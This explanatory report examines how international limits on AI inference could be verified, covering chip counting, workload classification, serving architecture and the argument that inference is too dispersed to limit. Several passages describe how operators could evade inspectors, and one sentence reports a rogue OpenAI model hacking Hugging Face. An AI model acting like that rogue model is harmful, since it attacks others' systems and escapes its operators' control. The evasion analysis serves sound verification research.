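# Verifying limits on AI inference when it runs in clouds, small clusters and consumer devices

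## What inference is and what an inspector would have to count

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, computer code, or the next step of a program that acts on its own. Training is the earlier process of making the model. Laws that use computing power to decide which AI models need oversight have so far applied that test only to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code, and found no obligations tied to inference in any of them.

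An international agreement to limit inference would need a verifier, a state or body that checks whether the parties comply. The verifier would have to inspect computers spread across many sites, owners and countries. Because of this, some people would leave inference out of the limits, some would monitor only the large providers and accept that the rest goes unchecked, and others would register chips without monitoring what they run.

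### The basic terms

These models are neural networks. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights as it makes mistakes, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model with more specialized examples, or with rewards for good outputs, and needs less computation. Ordinary inference does not change the weights.

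A model's weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. A replica is a complete running copy of a model that can answer requests without contacting other copies.

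AI chips are the specialized processors that do this work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples. A cluster is a group of these chips wired together to share a job, and a data center is the building, or part of one, that houses them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that this unit compares each chip's performance with that of Nvidia's H100. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two H100e.

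That unit is convenient but slightly misleading for inference, because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of the research group's data and findings, puts one year's growth in "agentic" inference capacity (the capacity to run models that carry out long tasks in many steps) at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. Each unit of arithmetic therefore came to support roughly three-quarters more inference of that kind within a year, an increase that a limit counting only arithmetic would have missed.

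### Locating, totaling, classifying

An inspector checking a limit has to find the hardware, add up how much work it did, and establish what kind of work that was. This division follows *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone and wants states to be able to stop it. The paper proposes that inspectors find the hardware by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, or that chips confirm their own location by how long a signal takes to reach known servers. Operators would keep a register of what their chips did, which inspectors would use to add up the work. To establish what kind of work it was, a verifier could re-run a sample of the registered work on a computer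 that both sides trust, or try to infer the type from outside measurements such as power draw.

Suppose a company declares a hall with 1,000 H100 chips, and inspectors count 1,000. Over thirty days those chips could supply 720,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The company's register and the power meters both show that the chips were busy for 500,000 of them. The company says all 500,000 went to a customer-service chatbot, but nothing the inspectors have seen so far confirms or contradicts this. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 report points out, so a claim that a site does "only inference" also needs to be verified. The company could have used the chips at night to post-train a new model. It could also have run copies of an agent that searches for flaws in other people's software, which is inference too.

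The reverse failure is also possible. The company could open its full register, and inspectors could re-run a sample of jobs and find each one as described, while an undeclared second hall operates across town.

Inspectors do not always have to classify every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center's operator can instead show what most of its chip-hours were used for, leaving too few for a violation. If the company in the example accounts for 400,000 of its 500,000 busy chip-hours, 100,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for even the smallest pre-training run in the range that Bengio and colleagues give (10,000 chips for a month, or 7.2 million chip-hours), unless many other halls contributed. But it is enough to run 17 replicas of a model continuously for that month, if each occupies eight chips (a round figure, for illustration). Whether that breaks the agreement depends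 on what it forbids.

Outside measurements are of limited use for the last job. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling, and nobody has systematically tested automatic classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads. Scher and Thiergart also expect workloads to be hard to classify by power draw when the operator is a capable state. They think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because the verifier could then record measurements of known jobs for comparison.

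### Why a training run is easier to see

A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. The most basic reason it stands out is that it is a single job, in which tens of thousands of chips or more work on the same set of weights for weeks or months. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes pre-training as a large, infrequent expense that a developer bears once per model generation, and inference as the continuing cost afterwards. For an inspector, training therefore has a beginning, an end and a size. Inference is an open-ended stream of small, mostly unrelated jobs, which a provider can stop, move or divide without losing much.

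Because training is a single job, the chips doing it must keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights, which takes connections of very high capacity. Replicas that answer separate requests exchange little data with one another, and what leaves the building is mostly text. Scher and Thiergart base a proposal on this difference. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the group's outside connection so tightly that it could carry the text of answers but not the data that training requires. The group could keep serving users but could not join a large training run. The restriction would do nothing to limit inference, because inference does not need a high-capacity outside connection.

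Outsiders can observe a data center's power more directly than its other features. Large training runs produce a sustained high load and need enormous sites. The largest data center that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites from satellite images and permits, as its *Impact Report 2025* describes. The same methods will find large inference services that occupy buildings just as big. But inference may also run in much smaller places, where these methods could miss it, because a replica needs only enough hardware to hold one model.

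An inspector would also have to watch more owners for inference than for training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organizations can afford. Many more can download smaller open-weight models and run them on conventional servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes this as an opportunity for poorer countries but also a risk, because users can remove the safeguards.

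This difference between training and inference is one of degree, and it may be shrinking. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers who wanted to evade a ban would spread a training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. If that becomes practical, training will also become somewhat harder to detect, and a verifier would have to look at fairly small sites regardless of what the agreement said about inference.

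### Reasons to limit inference, and four ways to do it

One reason to include inference, even though it is so much harder to see, is that computation at run time can make a model more capable. Developers now let models work through long intermediate reasoning before they answer, or sample many attempts at a problem. Bengio and colleagues credit this "inference-time scaling" with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Ansari uses hypothetical figures to illustrate how it could affect a training limit. A capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes heavily at run time. That hundredfold reduction would put the model well under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

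The other reason is that once the weights exist, an operator can run as many copies at once as the available chips will hold. A limit on training controls which models are created, but not how many copies of them run. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training in their report, but acknowledge that international coordination may later have to turn to inference or post-training.

"A limit on inference" could mean at least four different rules, though, and they call for different evidence.

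| What the rule limits | Example | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | No country may run inference on more than a set number of H100e | Where the country's AI chips are, how powerful they are, and which of them serve inference |
| Use per provider | No company may spend more than a set number of chip-hours a month on inference | Who used which chips, rented ones included, and for how long |
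| Particular models | Nobody may run models above a set capability outside approved sites | Which weights each replica runs, and that no copies run elsewhere |
| Particular uses | Nobody may use models to attack computer networks | What the requests and outputs contain, or at least who sends them and for what purpose |

Verifying a ceiling on capacity comes closest to simply counting chips. If the ceiling covered every AI chip regardless of purpose, the verifier would not need to classify chips by use, but the ceiling would restrict training, medical research and chatbots alike. If it covered only inference, an operator near the limit would have a reason to relabel some of its inference chips as serving another purpose.

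Limits per provider are hard to apply because the company that owns chips may not be the one using them. Epoch AI separately estimates how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A cluster's location doesn't show who is using it either, since customers reach many clusters remotely through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). As Ansari stresses, the company that trains a model, the company that serves it and the customer who sends the requests are often three separate parties. Before anyone counted chip-hours, negotiators would have to agree on a rule stating whose total they belong to.

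A single missed copy can also break a rule about particular models. Scher and Thiergart call inference difficult to monitor because all of it must be known. Their most promising answer is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a data center, and then to monitor that data center closely. This could work for a model whose owner has kept the weights private, but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

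Rules about how inference is used require the most intrusive evidence. Measuring total computation is almost no help in checking them, because a forbidden use may need only a small amount. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests, unlike monitoring a training run, directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology.

### The UN brief and its five claims

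The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief from 2025, gives five reasons for verifying AI through its computing hardware ("compute"): compute is necessary, detectable, excludable (states can withhold it), quantifiable and concentrated. The brief is the independent assessment of the Board's scientists and does not necessarily reflect the UN's position. Its evidence comes mostly from the development of frontier models, so the five claims need to be checked again for inference.

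Quantifiability carries over best, because an H100 is the same chip whatever it runs. The Board also makes a bolder claim about classification, that people could verify now or soon how compute is allocated between training and inference. The tools it describes include tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips. Verifiers could add these to existing hardware, but the Board concedes that they cannot attest to the content of a computation. Because training and inference differ in their traffic, such devices could plausibly distinguish the two, but they could hardly distinguish permitted inference from forbidden inference. For more ambitious mechanisms inside the chips, the Board reports expert estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

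Inference needs compute, so necessity holds as well, but the amount needed keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so much of the drop probably came from smaller and more efficient models. A verifier therefore has to worry about smaller quantities of hardware each year for the same level of capability. Excludability is also weakening, because a state can refuse to sell new chips but cannot recall published weights, and would struggle to recall the ordinary computers that can run smaller models.

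The Board bases its case for detectability on the physical size of "large clusters and data centers", so the case applies to inference at large sites but not at small ones.

The claim that AI is concentrated has two parts. The first is that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This applies equally to inference, because the same chips are used for training and inference. The second is that only a few companies have the means to develop frontier AI, but this doesn't mean that only a few can run AI at scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing capacity is in use outside the top laboratories, although the author thinks this could change within a few years as OpenAI and Anthropic grow.

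The reporting system that the Board calls promising shows how much the argument depends on the way training works. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notice before granting access. At first, the system would cover only large training runs. An inference service has no comparable point at which to give notice, because it can start with a handful of users and grow request by request. Ansari notes that a provider checking its inference customers would face a high volume of small requests, many generated by other programs, whereas training involves a few large customers who book machines for a long time.

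## How a model is served from many separate machines

An inference service can grow in small steps because it can handle each request independently. The machine that answers a request needs the model's weights and the user's text, and nothing from the machines answering other requests, so a provider can spread replicas of the model over many buildings. But the chips within a replica depend heavily on one another, and serving many requests together costs much less per request than serving a few.

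### One request from start to finish

*RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that the Chinese retail and cloud company Alibaba uses to run its models. When a user sends a question, a front-end program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. It sends the question's length to a coordinating program, which picks a machine with room for the question. The front end then sends the tokens directly to that machine.

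The first stage of the computation is prefill, in which the model processes all the question's tokens in parallel. At each attention layer, where tokens draw on one another, it computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. The keys determine how much a later token draws on each earlier one, and the values hold the information it draws. The machine stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for which a question of 8,000 tokens produces a cache of about 280 megabytes.

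The next stage is decoding. The model generates one token, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and uses the cache to generate the next token. After each step, the software checks whether the answer is complete. Meanwhile, the front end turns the tokens back into text and streams it to the user. When the answer is complete, the machine either frees the cache's memory or keeps the cache for a while in case the conversation continues.

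The two stages strain the hardware differently. Prefill applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Decoding does little arithmetic per step, but the chips must move the weights from memory to their processors at every step, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory. Decoding usually takes longer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests made to a commercial platform over a year and found that decoding dominated the time from request to finished answer.

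### Why replicas can be in different buildings

Replicas of a model that are handling different requests don't need to communicate, because neither answer depends on the other. Each answer depends on the model's fixed weights, the user's own text and, usually, some randomness in word choice. In training, by contrast, the chips have to keep combining their corrections to the weights, or they would end up training different models. A training run therefore stalls if the link between two of its sites fails for long, while two replicas that lose their link can both keep answering their own users.

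Distance also adds relatively little time. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a UC Berkeley system for routing requests between regions, puts the network delay between regions at up to 200 milliseconds. That is short compared with a model's answer, which often takes seconds or tens of seconds, though it would be long for a web page that takes a few tens of milliseconds to process.

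Operators can also save money by using distant machines, because demand peaks at different hours in different time zones. Xia and colleagues calculated from a public record of chatbot conversations in five regions that a provider could cut its costs by 40.5% if it bought enough machines for the global peak and shared them, rather than equipping each region for its own peak. Their working system saved 25%. A provider with replicas in several countries therefore has a financial reason to move requests between them from hour to hour. If an agreement limited inference by country, each country's total would rise and fall with this traffic even if no hardware moved.

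*Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* shows the usual layout on a small scale. In this 2026 experiment, researchers rented single-chip servers in four parts of the United States and ran two or four copies of a model with eight billion weights. Each copy ran on four servers in the same data center, but the copies could be far apart. A load balancer (a program that distributes requests) divided the work evenly among the copies.

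### Why small installations pay more per answer

During decoding, the chips must read the model's weights from memory once per step, whether they are serving one request or several hundred. Serving software therefore batches the requests in progress, so the chips can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. The requests in a batch do not exchange information.

Epoch AI turns this into a pair of formulas for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At 4 bits per weight the model takes about 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to move the weights once, or 868 milliseconds over the 1,000 steps of an answer. Prefill adds about one more. For each request in the batch, the rack also has to read that request's own cache, which takes another 0.5 milliseconds over the whole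 answer. With B requests in the batch:

time to move data ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request for prefill and 0.5 for decoding:

time for arithmetic ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

Well-designed software overlaps data movement and arithmetic by starting on new requests' prefill while decoding waits for memory, so the slower of the two determines the speed. With 100 requests, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 150, so the processors are idle most of the time and one more request adds almost no time. The two times are equal at about 870 requests. By then the rack's output has risen from about 109,000 tokens a second to about 667,000, and adding more requests slows every answer without raising output. (Epoch AI also gives a lower figure of 0.3 milliseconds for the decoding arithmetic, which would make the times equal at about 1,090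 requests.) With questions of 25,000 tokens, the gains stop at about 130 requests, because the arithmetic grows faster with length than the data does.

These figures are idealized. When Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark runs, the rack's estimated output fell to about 400,000 tokens a second, which may still be high. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the same family of models on GB200 racks with about 1,203 requests in progress and 64 tokens a second for each user, or about 77,000 output tokens a second in total. That is a fifth of Epoch AI's figure, although Epoch AI allows slower answers of 35 tokens a second.

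The measurements confirm that batching greatly reduces the cost per token. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a million tokens on these racks at $0.70 with about 27 requests in progress, $0.33 with 167, and $0.06 with 1,203. But users in the smallest batch got their answers more than twice as fast as those in the largest.

The model fits on far less hardware than a rack. Nvidia publishes tested set-ups in which one copy of Kimi K2.6 occupies eight H200 chips or four of the newer B200s, and either set fits in a single server. The cloud company Lambda measured 1,408 output tokens a second on one B200 server with 32 requests in progress, or 44 per user. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* puts the cost on H200s at $0.32 per million tokens with about 43 requests in progress and $0.39 with about 21.

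A busy rack thus costs roughly a fifth as much per token as a server of older chips, while a nearly empty rack costs more per token than the server. The ratio is rough because SemiAnalysis warns against comparing set-ups that separate prefill from decoding with those that don't. Still, it suggests that cost pushes ordinary commercial traffic toward large, busy sites, which are easier for a verifier to find. But an operator who wanted to stay hidden might well accept paying five times as much.

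### What sixteen H100s could serve

The draft agreement from MIRI's Technical Governance Team sets its registration threshold at 16 H100s, so we used Epoch AI's formulas to calculate what a cluster of that size could do with Kimi K2.6. The results below are our own and were not published by Epoch AI.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 500 of them. The calculation assumes each chip can move 3.35 terabytes a second and perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit. It keeps the questions at 8,000 tokens and the answers at 1,000. From the benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated that real systems achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds at every step. At those percentages, the 16 chips together move about 16 terabytes and perform about 10 quadrillion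 operations a second.

With 100 requests in progress, each decoding step moves 500 gigabytes of weights and 28 gigabytes of cache. The step takes 33 milliseconds, or 38 with the fixed delay, and produces 100 tokens, one per user. The cluster produces about 2,650 tokens a second. Generating all 100 answers takes 38 seconds, but the arithmetic alone would take only 7, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

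With 1,000 requests, each step moves 778 gigabytes and takes 53 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth would allow about 19,000 tokens a second. At 16-bit precision, though, the arithmetic takes about 70 milliseconds, or 75 with the fixed delays, which limits output to about 13,000 tokens a second. At 8-bit precision the arithmetic takes half as long, and memory bandwidth is the limit again.

| Requests in progress | Precision of the arithmetic | What sets the limit | Output tokens a second, all users | Per user |
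|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16-bit | Memory bandwidth | about 2,650 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 16-bit | Arithmetic | about 13,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 8-bit | Memory bandwidth | about 19,000 | 19 |

All of these speeds fall short of the 35 tokens a second per user that Epoch AI treats as the minimum people will find acceptable. A smaller batch wouldn't help much, because moving all the weights takes 31 milliseconds however few users there are. (A very small batch can skip some of the weights, as explained below.) Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, could help more. Epoch AI estimates an overall speedup of 1.6 to 2 times, which would give each of 100 users between 42 and 53 tokens a second. Some operators wouldn't need that speed, such as those running programs overnight with nobody waiting for the output.

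The H200 benchmark partly tests the formulas. SemiAnalysis measured 24 tokens a second per user with about 43 requests in progress. The formulas predict 20 if the copy ran on eight chips, as in Nvidia's set-up, and each chip moved 4.8 terabytes a second, so they are in the right range for a single server. The 16-chip result is less certain because 16 H100s normally occupy two servers, and the connection between servers is slower than the connections inside them. The figures for 1,000 requests are the least certain because they are so far from the 43 or so requests in the benchmark. Output also depends on the size of the weights. The software firm Lushbinary lists the released 4-bit version at about 594 gigabytes, which would reduce the output at 100 requests to about 2,300 tokens a second.

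Longer questions also take up more memory. The 780 gigabytes left after loading the weights could hold the caches for nearly 2,800 questions of 8,000 tokens each, but for only about 170 questions of 128,000 tokens each, a length that long coding sessions can reach. The real numbers would be lower because the serving software also needs some of that memory.

A newer model may not fit on 16 H100s. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than those GPUs can hold. SemiAnalysis runs it on H200s spread over several servers. To run K3 on 16 H100s, an operator would have to compress the weights further or keep some of them in slower memory. The effect of a fixed threshold therefore depends on which models are available at the time. It could become stricter for the largest models while the smaller models that run below it improve.

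### What ties the machines together

Chips depend on each other most within a replica. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the software splits the weights over several, and *WarmServe* (2025) explains that those chips must synchronize their results at certain stages of the computation. They do this for every token. A slow connection would delay each step, so operators normally keep all the chips of a replica at the same site.

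Many of the largest models also run more efficiently on bigger groups of chips. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights (32 billion of the trillion in K2.6). An operator can place different experts on different chips, but then needs enough requests to keep every chip busy. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that adding servers to such a group can increase the output of each server as well as the total. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an installation of 12 connected servers, each with eight H100s, that produced 22,300 output tokens a second per server on 2,000-token prompts. An inspector looking for the most efficient inference would therefore look for clusters of around a hundred or more connected chips, well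 above the minimum needed to hold the model.

Many providers run prefill and decoding on different machines so that they can size and equip each stage separately. This also requires a fast connection between the machines, because the prefill machine has to send the whole KV cache to the decoding machine. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that one eight-chip copy of MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache at about 60 gigabits a second when it processes 32,000-token prompts. At that rate, a cluster of 512 chips would need to send 3.8 terabits a second, which in practice keeps both stages in one data center.

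Newer model designs store much less data per token, so the machines that serve a model may not need such fast links between them. The Moonshot and Tsinghua team modeled a service in which 32 H200s handle the prefill of long questions and send the caches to a second cluster of 64 H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip. The link between the clusters would carry only 13 gigabits a second on average. The team calculated 54% more throughput than from 96 H20s in one cluster, but only about 15% more for the same money. These results come from a mathematical model based on measured speeds, not from a service with real users.

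If providers adopt this design, it will complicate Scher and Thiergart's proposal to restrict a group's outside connection so that it can carry text but not training data. At roughly four bytes per token, the 13,000 tokens a second in the example above amount to less than half a megabit a second, so a verifier could set a very tight cap without disturbing a service that sends only text. But a provider that sends caches between sites would need thousands of times more bandwidth, and the verifier would then need some way to tell cache traffic from training traffic.

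Caches also tie a user to a particular replica, but only briefly. The machine that handled a user's previous question can reuse the stored keys and values for a follow-up and skip most of the prefill. A machine without the cache just has to repeat the prefill. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the load balancer first picks the few least busy replicas and then chooses the one likely to hold most of the conversation. In the example they traced, one user's requests to one model stayed mostly on one replica when demand was low but spread over many when it was high, leaving duplicate caches. About 99% of reuse happened within 15 minutes of the previous request. *GORGO* (2026) extends this routing across regions by weighing network delay along with load and cached text.

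The load balancer may be the most useful part of the system for an inspector, because it has to keep track of every replica it can send work to. At Alibaba, the coordinating program tracks the load on each machine, and Guo and colleagues describe identifiers that let operators follow a request through the components that handled it. With access to such records, an inspector could list the replicas behind a product and compare them with the chips the company declared. The records would not show a replica that the company ran outside the system.

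Replicas also need new weights whenever the provider changes the model. Alibaba first sends a limited share of its traffic to a new version and reverts to the old one if errors or delays increase. But weight transfers are rare and go in one direction. A 500-gigabyte file takes less than seven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and someone could also carry it in on a disk. An operator can keep using old weights indefinitely, so cutting a site off from the network would not disable a copy already there.

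### How many machines one provider used

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures for one day of its service. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025), an unofficial English version, gives 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average for the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the peak was 2,224 chips. The servers handled all traffic from the website, the app and outside developers. They took in 608 billion tokens, reading 56.3% of them from caches, and generated 168 billion. At the reported speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second per answer, about 90,000 answers must have been in progress at any moment. Sixteen H100s producing 2,650 tokens a second would generate about 230 million a day, roughly one seven-hundredth of DeepSeek's output, although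 with a different model.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). So at the time, the company needed about as many chips to serve its users as it had used to train the model. By September 2026, Alibaba's system was processing hundreds of trillions of tokens a day for about 100 models, more than a hundred times DeepSeek's earlier total.

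DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training at night, when demand fell, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the company's account. An inspector who visited only at midday would have classified those servers as inference hardware, even though they could have been training a model that night.

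## The case that inference is too dispersed to limit

If an inspector shuts down one replica, the others keep running, and the operator can start a new one wherever there are enough chips. Some people would therefore leave inference out of any international limit. At its strongest, their argument has six premises:

1. Replicas work independently, so an operator can spread them over many sites.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and nobody can trace or recall the copies.
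3. Developers have already published the weights of capable models.
4. Some of those models run on ordinary hardware that many people own.
5. To check that hardware, a verifier would have to inspect private machines and see what people do with them.
6. If a limit binds only the providers that a verifier can see, users will move to others.

A limit would then burden the providers that cooperate and do little to reduce inference overall. Most people who defend these premises do so for other purposes, and some would reject the conclusion.

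### Spreading and copying models

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, writes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference for users "can be much more easily spread between different locations" than training. He was considering a future in which developers improve their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each task. Developers would then have less need for single sites so large that they require their own power plants, and governments would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centers. He also sees more room for small providers. Models have so far been expensive to make and cheap to serve, which favors a few companies with very many customers, but that advantage shrinks if every answer is expensive.

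Even supporters of open-weight models concede that nobody can control the copies. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) opposes a ban on such models but acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it, including OpenAI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) worry more about the risks than these companies do, but agree in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a published model. They add that open models "rapidly close the performance gap" with private ones, though a gap remains.

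At least one company has already relied on an open model for demanding work. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, the company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model. Its reason, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, was that closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

The claim about ordinary hardware has weaker support. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, wants developers to build them for use "at every scale from local or edge devices" (phones, laptops and other equipment near the user) up to the cloud, but this is a goal rather than evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that the most powerful consumer graphics chips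 are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. But a large model also needs a lot of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion weights, with no room left for the cache. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and needs a whole server, which is equipment for a company rather than a household. Most people therefore can't run the most capable open models at home, and the argument depends on whether the models they can run are capable enough to matter.

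### What a verifier would have to see

The privacy objection is strongest against rules about how people use models. Harack and colleagues explain that checking use requires much more information that is private or security-sensitive than checking development does, which raises "legitimate fears about information exposure" for individuals and institutions. Even the full text of a request may not show whether it is harmful. A security researcher and a criminal could both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program, so a verifier would need to know who was asking and why. The verifier would also have to examine a large share of all requests, because even a small amount of use might help someone create a biological or cyber weapon.

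Ord's essay suggests that a verifier could not avoid this problem by inspecting only the models. He writes that laws based on training compute regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Like Ansari, he expects heavy computation at run time to make up for less training. His rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much training, though he cautions that many methods stop helping beyond some point. If he is right, the same downloaded model could be harmless or dangerous depending on how long someone runs it, and an inspector could not tell which from the file alone.

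The objection is much weaker against a limit on the number of chips. Counting chips doesn't involve reading anyone's requests, and supporters of chip registration reply that states can regulate chips like other goods. Sending an inspector into someone's home to count chips would still be intrusive, so the objection still has some force for people who own very few.

### Where the users would go

The signatories of the July letter warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". Two days earlier, more than 200 startups had told the US government in a letter that restricting access to foreign models could weaken American startups, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Both letters are about open models rather than a ceiling on inference, and many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia,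 for instance, sells chips to companies that want to run models themselves.

Hugging Face is better evidence, because it did change models when a restriction hindered its work. Some companies may switch even without a restriction. CNA reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have recommended running open models in customers' own data centers to control costs.

But the displaced work still needs chips. To match DeepSeek's output of February 2025, operators would need roughly 700 clusters of 16 H100s running Kimi K2.6, or about 150 if users accepted answers at half the speed. A person with a few requests would need only a small part of one cluster, but a large service would need hundreds with spare chips. It would have trouble moving to where the verifier couldn't detect it unless a country outside the agreement offered it large sites. It might also rent the chips from a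 cloud provider that the verifier already monitors, and then the limit would still apply despite the change of model.

### Slowing research without slowing use

Another reason to leave most inference alone is that it is useful. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American policy organization, wrote *Should we pace AI self-improvement* as a 2026 guest post for the blog Noahpinion. The post is mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If such research becomes dangerous enough, Fist and Khan would have experts set thresholds for the riskiest activities and give companies incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research or bringing existing AI to more users. They criticize a proposed ban on AI data centers because it would also prevent new computing capacity from contributing to economic growth.

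*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five tests for new policies, including that they minimize "any slowdown in the diffusion of existing AI capabilities". A general limit on inference would almost certainly fail that test.

Neither post depends on the claim that inference is impossible to check, and the authors want governments to speed up work on verification technology. Their proposal would require some of that technology, because much of automated AI research is inference. A model answers requests when it writes training code or chooses the next experiment, just as it does when it writes code for a bank, and a verifier would need to distinguish the two uses. The verifier could do most of this inside a few frontier companies, so the dispersion of inference elsewhere would matter much less.

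### Data centers and mobile devices

Harack and colleagues agree that governing the use of models is generally harder than governing their development, but they conclude that states could verify rules about both in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They estimate that a crash program at a small number of important sites would take about one year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. In reaching this conclusion, they assume that developers can split training over many small data centers with little loss, so they already expect a verifier to deal with small data centers as well as large ones.

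In one version of the scheme, devices on a data center's network record a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data that passes through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the operator altered the records later. The verifier then picks some requests at random. Because the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones will be picked, it can't prepare a compliant set for inspection. The operator sends the full records of those requests to a neutral data center that both sides have built and secured. Software there checks that the records match the codes and comply with the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

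Most existing methods of verifying inference are many times slower than the inference itself, so verifiers need to sample. Sampling is much better at catching common violations than rare ones. If one request in a hundred breaks a rule, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one violation. If one in a million does, the chance is about 0.05%. A verifier could therefore catch a data center that devoted a noticeable share of its work to something forbidden, but would probably miss a single dangerous conversation.

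The study is much more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, above all weapons. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy find countermeasures, so states would resist inspections. The owner could also install different software after the inspectors left. The study considers several ways around these problems, such as showing that a device has too little computing power for full autonomy, or keeping sealed logs that a state opens long after a conflict. It still rates the prospects for verifying such rules as "limited", even after five years of serious work.

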